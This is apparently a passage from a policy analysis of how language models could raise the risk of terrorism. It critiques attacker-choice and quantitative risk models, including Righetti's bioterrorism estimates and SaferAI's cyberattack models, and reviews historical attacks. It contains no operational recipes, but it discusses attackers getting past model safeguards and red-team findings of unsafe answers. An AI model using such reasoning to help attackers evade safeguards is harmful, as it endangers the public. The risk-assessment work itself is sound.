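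It is also doubtful that attackers always follow the choice rule. In *In the Opponent's Shoes*, Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller observe that most of these models assume fully rational terrorists with constant preferences. They want modellers to allow for emotions and what a Mass Transit article about their study, also titled *In the Opponent's Shoes*, calls "visceral factors". But *Terrorist Decision Making in the Context of Risk* reports that terrorists of many ideologies weigh security and risk continuously and rationally. Both could be right, since an attacker may choose his target in a rage and then be very careful not to get caught.

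The analyst's list of options is another weak point, because an attack she hasn't thought of gets no probability. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central limitation of current risk analysis for advanced AI. They propose that one team keep inventing detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. That should make the list longer, though nobody can tell when it is complete.

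### The defence of simpler models

In 2010 the risk analyst Barry Ezell and four colleagues defended using ordinary probabilities for terrorism. One of the four was von Winterfeldt, whose study of al-Qaeda's objectives came out the same year, so a person can evidently support both approaches. Brown and Cox quote the group's main claims that expected consequences are a useful "first-order indicator" of terrorism risk and that any probability, whether of an attack or an earthquake, depends on what the analyst currently knows. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already take account of what terrorists know, and that Brown and Cox had not shown that methods illustrated with toy examples would work on a realistic scale.

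Brown and Cox reply that a toy example is enough to refute a general claim, and that analysts can't take into account something only the terrorists know. Brown and Cox invent records of about 2,100 attacks in which type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%. A defender with these records would protect against A. But skilled attackers had made most of the A attempts, and unskilled attackers nearly all of the B attempts. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while unskilled attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. If better defences against A push everyone towards B, both groups will succeed about twice as often as they did with A.

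The two sides also disagree about forecasting records. Ezell cited a US military system for predicting political crises whose standards included 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of that system which found that naive models, based largely on whether a conflict was already under way, came close to 80% but missed every new conflict. The same problem applies to rare attacks. Someone who predicts every year that there will be no biological attack will nearly always be right, but will miss any attack that occurs.

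Brown and Cox also cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' forecasts of political events were slightly worse than random guesses. But this also counts against the threat formula's critics, since a model of an attacker's choice needs experts to estimate several uncertain numbers, for his values, costs and beliefs, instead of one. Brown and Cox complain that nobody has shown the formula to do better than chance, but two small studies of animal-rights campaigners are weak evidence that the alternatives do.

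A choice model is still more useful than an expert's single probability for judging the effect of a new language model, because an analyst can change p or c and see whether the attacker's decision changes, without asking the expert again. She also doesn't need to know the attacker's values exactly. Brown and Cox recommend choosing a defence that holds up across the whole range of possibilities. In the switching example, an analyst who knows only that the group values the new method at between 15 and 40 can say that it won't switch while p is below 22.5% and will once p is above 60%. If tests show that p is 3%, she can predict the group's choice without knowing more about its motives, but if p is 40% she needs to know more.

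## Numerical risk models that count willing attackers

Unlike models of an attacker's choice, numerical risk models include the number of attackers. Their usual form is

expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

This is the earlier formula for expected harm, with the attempt rate split into the number of actors multiplied by the attempts each one makes. The split is useful because a language model could bring in new attackers, save existing ones time, or both.

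Suppose 200 criminal groups each attack ten companies a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is $50 million a year. A language model then raises the chance of success to 8%. If nothing else changes, the expected damage rises to $80 million. But if 50 more groups join in and every group has time for 12 attacks a year, it rises to 250 × 12 × 8% × $500,000 = $120 million. A capability evaluation can help estimate only part of each of these factors.

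| Term | What a capability evaluation can help estimate | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | How many people could do the work with the model | How many of them want to |
| Attempts per actor | How much time the model saves on each attempt | Whether attackers use that time for more attacks |
| Chance of success | How well people do on the steps tested | How long attackers persist, and what defenders do |
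| Damage per success | Whether the model puts larger targets within reach | How much damage attackers want to do |

### Six parameters for an epidemic

Righetti (2025) used this approach to work out what a laboratory trial of a language model would imply for the risk of an attack. His report, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the AI policy research non-profit GovAI, covers one scenario, in which one to five people, acting without orders from a terrorist organisation or a state, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose small groups partly because, like the novices in safety frameworks, they may have the most to gain from a model. He leaves out states, larger organisations and agents that don't spread from person to person, and suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

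His formula is

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

He estimates the first four parameters separately for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else who could afford the equipment.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the education and money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
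| L: share who could make the virus in a working laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| O: share of those who would also succeed in the real world | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: number per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| E: chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| D: deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti introduces the model as starting from actors who have both the resources and the intent, but the formula has a separate term for each. A counts people with the education and money, regardless of their intent. R covers intent, which he defines roughly as spending at least a month trying to turn a virus into a weapon.

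He estimated A by scaling up American statistics on degrees and household wealth to the whole world. These are the best-supported numbers in the model, along with those on the severity of epidemics, which come from the history of natural pandemics.

L was harder to estimate because Righetti knew of no public experiment on how well novices do this kind of laboratory work. He relied on an earlier panel of 12 experts, who had put novices' chances of success at 0–5% and those of highly skilled people at 55–75%, and on a survey of 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting. He also estimated how long attackers would keep trying, using past terrorist plots and the survey, and checked the result against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of the remaining people give up each time the effort doubles. Of those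 who put in a month, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year.

Willingness to persist matters a great deal for novices. According to the survey answers, about 85% of the science graduates who succeed would be willing to work for six months or more. Their chance of success therefore also depends on how badly they want the result, and a model would have to speed up the work considerably to help the many who would give up sooner.

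O accounts for the difference between a laboratory exercise and a secret project, where the attacker must also get materials and avoid the police. Among other evidence, Righetti used a database in which 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon had succeeded. He raised the general rate because anyone who can do the laboratory work is probably unusually capable. He writes that he raised it to 50% for novices, but his tables list 26% or 33%, and some of them label the row as the share of people caught or stopped. The calculations come closest to his published totals with 26%.

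For E, he multiplied rough probabilities that a suitable known virus exists, that the attacker picks it, and that it spreads. This gave 16%, which he rounded to about 20%. He drew heavily on private conversations with experts and left out some of the reasoning because it was sensitive, so outsiders can't fully check this number.

### From 0.15% to 1%

For each group, A × L × O gives the number of people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying by R gives the chance that one of them does so in a given year.

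- Biology PhDs: 150,000 × 20% × 65% = 19,500 people. At 0.3 per million, the chance is 0.585% a year.
- Science graduates: 20 million × 1% × 26% = 52,000 people. At 0.03 per million, the chance is 0.156%.
- Everyone else: 200 million × 0.05% × 26% = 26,000 people. At 0.01 per million, the chance is 0.026%.

The total risk of an attack is about 0.77% a year. One attack in five causes an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.15%, or about one epidemic every 650 years. The PhDs account for three-quarters of this risk, although they make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted.

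Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 3,800 expected deaths a year. Righetti reports 2,000, apparently because his figure is the median of many simulations, while the 2.5 million is an average raised by a few extremely deadly epidemics. Both annual figures are averages over centuries, with no deaths in nearly every year and possibly millions in a very bad one.

Righetti then imagines a model that, in a randomised trial, raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months from 1% to 11%. A separate panel of judges finds that it also helps them write satisfactory attack plans. In this scenario, the annual risk of an epidemic rises sevenfold to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that this would count as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness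 Framework.

He changes several other numbers besides the 10-point rise, so this can't be attributed to the rise alone. Adding his changes one at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Change, added to those above it | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
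| Everyone else's laboratory success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Science graduates and everyone else become twice as willing to try | 1.13% |

The last figure differs slightly from 1.05% because Righetti ran simulations instead of multiplying single values. The trial itself would justify only the step to 0.47%, a threefold rise. Nearly half of the total increase comes from the assumption that more people would try. But if willingness had doubled and nobody's ability had changed, the risk would have risen only from 0.15% to 0.19%.

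He explains in a footnote that more people might try if they know that AI greatly improves their chances. This is reasonable, but an elevenfold improvement in the chance of success could just as well lead to five times as many attempts, or to no more than before. He leaves the PhDs' willingness unchanged, although their chance of success doubles too. He also leaves O unchanged, even though the model helps with planning in this scenario, because he assumes that this help roughly offsets the lower natural ability of the people who would now get that far.

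The starting level of 1% is also questionable. In Hong and colleagues' later laboratory trial, 6.6% of the novices who had only the internet finished the core tasks, though they worked with a harmless virus. The models in that trial would not have met Righetti's threshold. If the true starting level were 5%, a rise to 15% would add the same 0.31 percentage points to the annual risk, but would roughly double the risk instead of tripling it.

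Righetti considers another scenario in which AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses. The annual risk rises only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths reach 52,000 because he assumes that each epidemic kills an average of 10 million people.

### How sure anyone can be

Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4% for today's annual risk of an epidemic and 0.15% to 12.75% for the risk with AI. The upper end of the range without AI is higher than his central estimate with it. The range with AI runs from about one epidemic every 650 years to about one every eight years.

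The ranges for the separate parameters show where this uncertainty comes from. For science graduates, the highest plausible value of A is four times the lowest. The ratio is 7 for O, 40 for L and 100 for R. It is also 100 for D, but that reflects real variation among natural epidemics, many of which researchers have recorded. Righetti rates the evidence on severity as high and on willingness as low, and he expects R to be harder to improve than the other parameters.

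Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own values. Their median estimate was a rise in annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, a little lower than his. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, GovAI's web summary of the report, uses these figures and puts the additional deaths at about 10,000 a year. The reviewers' agreement with his estimate is weaker evidence than it appears, because they had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, which may have drawn their answers towards his. They also disagreed with one another so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

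### Counting people who would try

Righetti tried to estimate R in four ways. He got about 0.01 per million science graduates a year from past cases of people who sought biological, chemical or similar weapons, and about 0.1 from a comparison with other rare violence, mainly attempts to assassinate American presidents. For a lower bound, he combined the number of people who hold certain extreme beliefs with how often people act violently on such beliefs, and got between 0.00002 and 0.01. Some respondents to his survey gave estimates as high as 100 per million, which he thought so unreasonable that they might have misread the question. The highest of these estimates is five million times the lowest. He settled on 0.03 for science graduates, giving the comparisons more weight than the survey.

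Public records may miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such an attack. Willingness also changes over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so a 30-year average may be a poor estimate for any single year.

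He discusses attackers' motives but doesn't include them in his formula. He considers that most terrorists want attention more than deaths, that a contagious disease would also kill their own supporters, and that people acting alone may have fewer supporters to worry about. These arguments persuaded him to choose a low number. Because the formula leaves motives out, it can't show how that number would change if, say, a doomsday movement grew or a popular film made epidemics fashionable among extremists. An analyst would have to choose a new number and enter it by hand.

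Righetti recognises that willingness and ability are linked. He writes that someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months' work and a 20% chance. He suggests that future models connect L and R formally, which would in effect add a choice rule to the risk model.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Cybercrime ought to be easier to model, since it happens every day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from an amateur's invoice fraud to a state's theft of weapons designs. Many of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage the risks of AI. Their method has six steps:

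1. Choose representative attacks, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method.
2. Divide the risk of each attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these terms for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose benchmarks, or standard tests, whose scores can represent what an AI system is able to do.
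5. Estimate what each term would be at different benchmark scores.
6. Combine the estimates by drawing values at random many times.

When choosing which attacks to model, Murray and colleagues considered treating the attacker's intent as a separate characteristic, but decided that it follows from the type of attacker and the method. In their ransomware models, for instance, criminals lock a company's files and steal its data because they want a payment. This assumption is usually true and keeps the number of models manageable, but it fixes intent within each model. If a ransomware gang started to destroy files for political reasons, the analysts would need another model.

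To estimate an attack's chance of success, these models divide it into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assume that the attacker must complete them all. The chance of success is then the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. An attack with five steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raised every step to 90%, the attack would succeed 59% of the time. Modest help with every step can therefore matter more than a large improvement to one step that was already easy.

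The estimates without AI come from security companies, government agencies, the police and news reports, and a specialist checked each model. Much of this data was two or three years old, which helped because few criminals were using AI then. But Murray and colleagues warn that the data are poor, and especially sparse on the number of attackers and attempts. Criminals don't publish how many people they employ or how often they fail, and companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputation.

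### From a test score to a number of gangs

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. They ranked its tasks by difficulty with help from language models, and a human expert checked part of the ranking. They linked every term of their risk model to one of the two benchmarks, whereas an earlier study by some of the same researchers had linked a benchmark to only one term.

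Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited to make the estimates accepted. All nine worked on the same model, in which a group of about ten criminals uses ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. The experts estimated ten terms, each for five different tasks, supposing each time that an AI system could solve that task and every easier one. Each expert therefore gave 50 best guesses, with a range and reasons for each. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them.

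Experts may be able to judge from a hacking puzzle whether an AI system could help someone break into a network, but judging how many criminal gangs there will be is much harder. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in any of the terms, so the link rests entirely on the experts' judgment. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which some of the nine attacks depend on. Many of the experts also struggled to say what a puzzle implied about getting a victim to pay.

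They disagreed about whether AI would bring in more attackers. Some pointed out that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. LockBit, a well-known ransomware group, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work independently with old code that was already public, particularly in countries with weak policing. The reply was that victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a known group. Another suggestion was that existing gangs would switch to this kind of attack, which would raise the number of attackers in the model without anyone new turning to crime.

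The experts thought that AI could save gangs a lot of time, because technical work takes up most of their time. But they weren't sure that gangs would want to attack more often, since that might draw police attention. Whether they would depends on their motives. A gang that wants as much money as possible might use the extra time for more attacks, while one that wants a comfortable income without getting caught might not.

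The experts' reasoning about the chance of success was more closely tied to the tests. For breaking into a network, they generally agreed that an AI system limited to the easier tasks would hardly help, while one that could solve the hardest might bring the chance of success close to 100%. They disagreed widely about some later steps, for example because success there might depend more on the victim's defences. They expected AI to affect more than the chance of success, but they disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the probabilities. Their disagreement about those quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit.

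### Language models as experts

The nine models together required thousands of estimates, too many for the human experts. Murray and colleagues therefore asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

The ransomware model that the nine experts had worked on allowed a comparison between the language model's estimates and human ones. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. In some cases it predicted that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one limited to easier tasks, which makes little sense because the more capable system can solve the easier tasks too.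 The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The other eight risk models rely on the language model's estimates alone. Its estimates differed most from the human experts' on the terms that a capability evaluation can't measure, and nobody knows whose were closer to the truth.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine models. It was lower for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The language model's rationale was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues attribute the lower estimates partly to its ranges being too narrow. The estimated risk would be considerably higher again if AI could solve every task in the benchmarks. AI has improved a lot since October 2025, so those results probably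 no longer describe current systems.

They also calculated how much each term contributed to the change in risk. Because the terms multiply, they compared the logarithms of the increases. In the invented example of the 200 criminal groups, the number of groups rises by a factor of 1.25, the attempts by 1.2 and the chance of success by 1.6, which together raise the risk by a factor of 2.4. By this method, new groups account for 25% of the change, additional attempts for 21% and the higher chance of success for 54%.

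No term was the most important in all nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, which the language model's output attributed to the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure. The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage each mattered a lot in some models and little in others. The four terms contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk, unlike in Righetti's model, where willingness and the size of the epidemic contribute more than the other terms. This may be a real difference between common crimes and an attack that has never happened, or it may arise because the language model's ranges tended to be narrower than people's.

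Murray and colleagues built two pairs of models to see whether AI would lead attackers to choose larger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for attacks on electricity networks. Since they estimated each model separately, a gang that moves from small companies to large ones could add to the risk in one model without reducing it in the other. Adding up the nine results therefore wouldn't give the change in total cybercrime, and they don't claim that it would.

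They also recognise that their method works badly for new kinds of attack, such as amateurs attacking a uranium plant, because the number of attackers without AI is then zero.

### Attempts that safeguards prevent

Both risk models assume that attackers get the AI system's full help. Righetti estimates the risk before any safeguards so that developers can judge how much safeguards would be worth. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but leave this factor out because determined attackers could still get past the safeguards of 2025.

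Safeguards can also prevent harm by delaying attackers until some give up. Suppose a red team finds that a model's refusals and account bans would turn a three-month project into a six-month one. By Righetti's estimates, of the people who put in a month, 32% would last three months but only 16% would last six. The safeguards would therefore roughly halve the number who persist to the end, even though everyone could eventually get past them.

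To turn a technical result into a number of abandoned attempts, this calculation has to assume how determined attackers are. The evidence for that assumption comes mainly from shootings and bombings. The surveyed experts thought people trying to start an epidemic would give up sooner, with about 5% lasting a year instead of 8%. A safeguard that slows attackers down would deter more of them if the experts are right. It would be much less effective against a few fanatics, who might be the most likely to succeed. Some people who gave up on a virus might buy a gun instead, so the number of attacks prevented may be smaller than the number of attempts abandoned.

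### Comparing the forecasts with events

Neither Righetti nor Murray and colleagues compare their forecasts with later attacks. For epidemics, we would learn very little from such a comparison in a human lifetime. The chance of 20 years without an epidemic of this kind is 97% if the annual risk is 0.15% and 81% if it is 1.05%, so 20 years without one would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

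Cyberattacks are common enough that estimates about them can be tested against real data. For example, Murray and colleagues could compare their estimate of the number of ransomware groups with police and industry counts a year later. They call their results illustrative and advise against using them directly for decisions. Even a correct forecast would be hard to interpret, because ransom payments can change sharply from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI.

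One part of the epidemic model is easier to check. If Righetti's values of R apply to everyone in each group, and not just to those who could succeed, then A × R gives the number of people who try each year:

150,000 × 0.3 per million + 20 million × 0.03 per million + 200 million × 0.01 per million ≈ 2.6.

Even without help from AI, the model implies that two or three people a year would spend at least a month trying to make a virus that could cause an epidemic, and that most of them would have no science degree. That would have been nearly 80 people over 30 years. Public records show far fewer, and the terrorists in those records who sought biological weapons mostly chose agents that don't spread between people. Either the model overstates how many people are willing, or most of them gave up or failed without any public report. Intelligence agencies and the police may have records that would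 help settle this.

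## What past attacks show about motive and capability

Terrorists have seldom used biological or chemical weapons, and those who did killed far fewer people than such weapons could kill. This may be because hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale, or because many people want to but can't. A language model can give people the ability to attack more easily than a reason to, so it would add much more to the danger in the second case.

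### Three cases

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs and tens of thousands of followers, who gave it hundreds of millions of dollars. It deliberately recruited talented people, including scientists. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult's leaders expected a police raid and apparently hoped the attack would disrupt it.

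Few terrorist groups have had as much money and scientific training as Aum Shinrikyo, so the low death toll of its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway suggests that the weapon was hard to make and use well. Klempner (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that Aum was highly motivated and still failed frequently. He blames a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing something and can't fully write down. Haste may also have contributed, in which case the cult could have killed more than 13 people with another year to prepare.

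Al-Qaeda's leaders were interested in nuclear weapons before September 2001. Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist who had lost his job because of his militant views, and told him that al-Qaeda had material for a bomb. The claim was almost certainly false, and the group had probably bought radioactive waste. In November 2001, bin Laden told a journalist that he had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Deterring the United States required only that Americans believe him, so his statements are weak evidence of how hard he was trying to get the weapons.

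The group's Iraqi branch went further and set off a series of crude chemical bombs in 2006 and 2007. According to the CIA officer who led the hunt for the bombers, the explosions killed people but the chemical did not. American forces killed or captured many of those responsible. The branch later became the Islamic State. Its chemical weapons were also weak, even though at one point it ruled more people than live in New York City and could tax them. These groups clearly wanted chemical weapons enough to build them, but their lack of skill and the armies trying to kill them limited what they could do.

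In 2001, someone posted anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters praised Allah and wished death to America and Israel, so they looked like the work of jihadists. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American government scientist who researched biological weapons and had access to secure laboratories. The FBI suggested that he wanted to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme he had worked on. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

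If the FBI was right that Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, he killed fewer people than the Aum members who attacked the subway, despite having far more skill. His goal may explain this better than his ability does. Some of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin, which suggests he may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible.

### Guns and trucks

After these attacks, American officials expected worse. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a biohazard suit. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because its leaders wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. Over the next two decades, terrorists made only crude chemical and biological weapons. Militants in Britain (2003), Germany (2018) and India (2025) took steps towards making the poison ricin, but none used it.

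One explanation is that terrorists prefer weapons that are cheap, easy to get and reliable. In 2016, a man with a semi-automatic weapon and no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters did. On New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14, one more than Aum killed in the subway. On this view, officials and commentators have repeatedly overstated the threat because they asked what terrorists could conceivably do and paid too little attention to what had worked.

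Terrorists' goals fit this explanation. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes terrorism as violent propaganda that groups use to seek publicity, legitimacy and recruits, as well as to intimidate. A shooting can achieve much of that. CSIS expects extremists to exploit AI opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group, have described using AI to improve existing methods, though Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* notes that such cases have not yet reached a catastrophic scale. Breaking Defense therefore calls on AI companies to treat conventional attacks as about as important as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire experts on terrorism.

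Terrorists' preference for guns and bombs is good evidence about what they will do next year if little changes, but weaker evidence about what they will do once other weapons become easier to make. A weapon's reliability depends on whether the attacker knows how to make and use it, so a preference for reliable weapons is partly a result of limited ability. Under the choice rule, attackers choose a gun because it is likely to succeed and requires few resources, and a language model could change both for the alternatives. Dynamite was also a new technology when Alfred Nobel patented it in 1867, and it contributed to the rise of modern terrorism later that century. Someone can therefore believe that the fears of 2003 were exaggerated and still worry about AI.

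### Ability as the main limit

Klempner, by contrast, argues that capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than motivation has, because anyone can want to cause mass harm but planning and carrying out an attack takes specialised knowledge. He cites a study of people involved in terrorist plots on their own between 1990 and 2012, which found that more than half were socially isolated. A language model could act as the partner or mentor they lacked. Klempner says nearly half of such people already consult bomb-making manuals, but he thinks a leading model may be able to help them work out why a particular attempt has failed, which a manual can't do.

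Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, agree that practical skill is a major obstacle, and argue that for biological weapons it is a greater one than obtaining materials. Living organisms evolve and are sensitive to handling, so turning them into weapons takes a long process of trial and error. They add that if developing such weapons were simple, more states and terrorist groups would have had satisfactory results. They cite a cult that poisoned salad bars with salmonella as evidence of how basic terrorists' use of biology has been.

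They draw a more reassuring conclusion than Klempner does. In 2024 they thought the AI of the time was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years, partly because much of what chatbots provided was already on the internet. Klempner's argument is about help with troubleshooting, which a web search can't easily provide. So they disagree largely about whether a model can teach practical skill through conversation. The best evidence is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which models from mid-2025 didn't clearly help novices finish the work. That trial can't settle the question for the stronger models Klempner was writing about.

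Klempner works for Alice, a company that provides AI safety services and so may benefit if customers share his concern. His evidence on current models comes from the company's tests in February 2026. Alice's specialists judged some of the answers highly unsafe and detailed enough to act on, but Klempner doesn't report that anyone tried to follow them. Like other red-teaming, the tests therefore leave out the practical difficulties that he blames for Aum's failures.

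He also relies on the dropout rule that Righetti used to argue that a model that saves attackers effort would let more of them finish. This supports his claim that ability matters, but the dropout rate also reflects motivation, since a more determined group would persist longer.

The weakest part of his case is the step from how easy it is to want mass harm to how many people want it. Most American adults can drive, and driving into a crowd takes very little skill or preparation, yet such attacks are rare. Lack of ability can't be the main reason there are so few attacks that kill a dozen people, and it seems much more likely that few people want to commit them. Causing an epidemic is much harder, so lack of ability must stop at least some of those who would like to do it. Whether motive or capability has been the limit may therefore depend on the kind of attack.

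### People who are both willing and able

Many people who worry about AI and biological weapons believe that few people have both wanted such weapons and been able to make them. Amodei, for example, claims that ability and motive are negatively correlated. Literary Hub's *What the Rise of AI Powered Weapons Reveals* offers another version of this idea. It cites an estimate that only 30,000 people in the world have the skills to create a new pathogen, and expresses the hope that none of them wants to use those skills for destruction. It argues that if chatbots raised the number to 300,000, the probability of a biological attack should increase tenfold.

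An empty overlap doesn't by itself show a negative correlation. If one person in a million would be willing to start an epidemic, whatever their training, then

expected number who are both willing and able = 30,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.03.

Two rare traits will seldom occur in the same person even if they are unrelated. Showing that scientists are less willing than other people to attempt an attack would require comparing their rate of attempts with everyone else's, and there are too few attempts to do this well.

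The tenfold increase also depends on the assumption that the 270,000 newcomers would be exactly as willing as the existing experts. If they were twice as willing, the number of people both willing and able would rise 19-fold. If they were only a tenth as willing, the number would not quite double. Righetti's estimates point towards the smaller increase, since he assumed that biology PhDs were ten times as likely to try as other science graduates. This may be because people are more likely to consider a method they already understand.

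Extremism and technical education have also overlapped more than the idea of two separate populations suggests. Of 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks between 1993 and 2005, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. Engineering was the most common subject. An engineer doesn't necessarily know how to grow a virus, but may be better placed than most people to learn with a model's help. Aum's members included scientists, and Ivins, if the FBI was right, had both the training and a motive.

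A few people have had both motive and capability, and they did not cause a catastrophe. That is somewhat reassuring about what would happen if a few more people became capable. It is less reassuring about what would happen if a model gave the same ability to thousands of people, because they might be the first capable group to include someone with the rare willingness to kill on a huge scale.

### Why low attempt rates are hard to interpret

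People seldom attempt what they think is impossible, so a low attempt rate may result from low capability. Suppose two countries each see one attempt a year to start an epidemic. In the first, 1,000 people would like to do it, but nearly all think it hopeless and only one tries each year. In the second, only one person a year wants to do it, and he tries regardless of his chances.

Suppose two countries each have one attempted attack a year. In the first, about 1,000 people would like to carry out an attack, but nearly all of them think it isn't feasible. In the second, only the person who makes the attempt wants to. If a language model then makes the attack look feasible, and one in ten of the people who want to attack in the first country decides to try, attempts there rise to 100 a year. The second country still has one, because nobody else wants to attack. A test of the model would give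 the same score in both countries, since its capabilities are the same.

An analyst could distinguish the two countries by finding the 999 people who considered an attack and gave up, but such people leave few traces. Some may never have told anyone, and the police may keep quiet about those they stopped. Even a completed attack can mislead investigators about motive, as the anthrax letters did. Similarly, Lentzos and colleagues' inference from the small number of successes would be convincing if many groups had tried hard and failed, but some may never have started because they expected to fail.

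There are also too few past attacks to estimate a reliable rate. If an attack happens at random once every 15 years on average, there is about a 14% chance that 30 years will pass without one. Two or three successful attacks would look like a sudden change in the threat even if they were only bad luck. Carpenter and colleagues warn about the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. This applies strongly here because the past attempts took place when few people had access to the help that a language model can now give.

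### What a first major attack could show

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog post, argues that a warning would come before a catastrophe. AI would make biological attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so a person who mailed anthrax might at first kill two people instead of one. The government would then panic and ban everything, long before anyone could destroy whole towns. The author acknowledges that attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt during the early stage, but thinks this less likely.

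The argument therefore depends on the attempt rate. If attempts occur at random and average one every five years, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 18%. At two a year, it is about 86%. A country with very few willing attackers would be safer in most years, but less likely to learn from a small attack what a new model had made possible.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an event. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI may occur. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defines "major" as a terrorism incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,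 or more than a billion dollars in damage.

A prediction of terrorism is partly a prediction about motive. A gang that attacked a hospital group for ransom could do a billion dollars of damage, but most people would call that crime, not terrorism. Investigators may therefore have to establish why the attackers acted before anyone can say whether the prediction came true, which took years in the case of the anthrax letters.

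Casper tells the Gazette that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. The choice of model would be only indirect evidence about the attacker. He might use an open-weight model to avoid monitoring, or because it is free and convenient. The police would also find it harder to learn what he had asked, unless they recovered his computer. If he had used a company's chatbot, the company's records might show whether he arrived with a plan or formed one during the conversations.

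He also expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by around Christmas 2026, because they usually trail the best closed models by about six months. The effect on cyberattacks could provide better evidence than a single biological attack, since people attempt cyberattacks all the time. A sharp rise in serious attacks soon afterwards would suggest that many willing attackers had lacked the ability or couldn't get past the safeguards. If the number hardly changed, attackers may have had little use for the new ability, or defenders may have used the same models to fix weaknesses first.

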